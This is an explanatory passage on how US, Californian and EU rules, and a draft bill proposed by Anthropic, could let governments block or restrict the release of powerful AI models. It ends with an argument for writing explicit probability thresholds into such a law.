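The US federal government has so far relied on powers that Congress created for other purposes. The order against Fable 5 was an export control, and Transformer calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds. The order also came after the model's release, when customers had begun to depend on it. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can offer the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing the models to trusted partners. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but they do not need the state's approval to release a model.

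Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that do not comply. Developers can still release a model without the Commission's prior approval.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei asked in June for mandatory testing for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic then gave legislators a draft bill. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model that would "imminently risk" killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or AI beyond human control. Developers would also have to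 test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. In November Amodei suggested that a federal centre for AI standards could decide when to require a pause.

Under a law of this kind, a developer that held back would no longer lose customers to a rival that did not, at least among companies that sell in the United States. The law would not bind a foreign laboratory that lets anyone download its models. Letting a company help write its own rules is also risky. Techzine fears that Anthropic could shape industry standards to its own advantage, and Amodei himself wrote in June that it is usually best for governments not to use their "grave powers" too hastily.

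The bill's test specifies how large the harm must be, but the phrase "imminently risk" does not specify how probable. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of enabling a cyberattack that costs $10 billion. Blocking the model for three months while the developer repairs its filters would prevent the attack and cost $200 million. The government should block it, because the expected harm is $1 billion. But the model would stay on sale if a court read the phrase as "more likely than not", and the government could block almost any powerful model if the court read it as "cannot be ruled out". Congress could avoid both results by writing a probability into the law for each size of harm, as aviation regulators do for aircraft failures.
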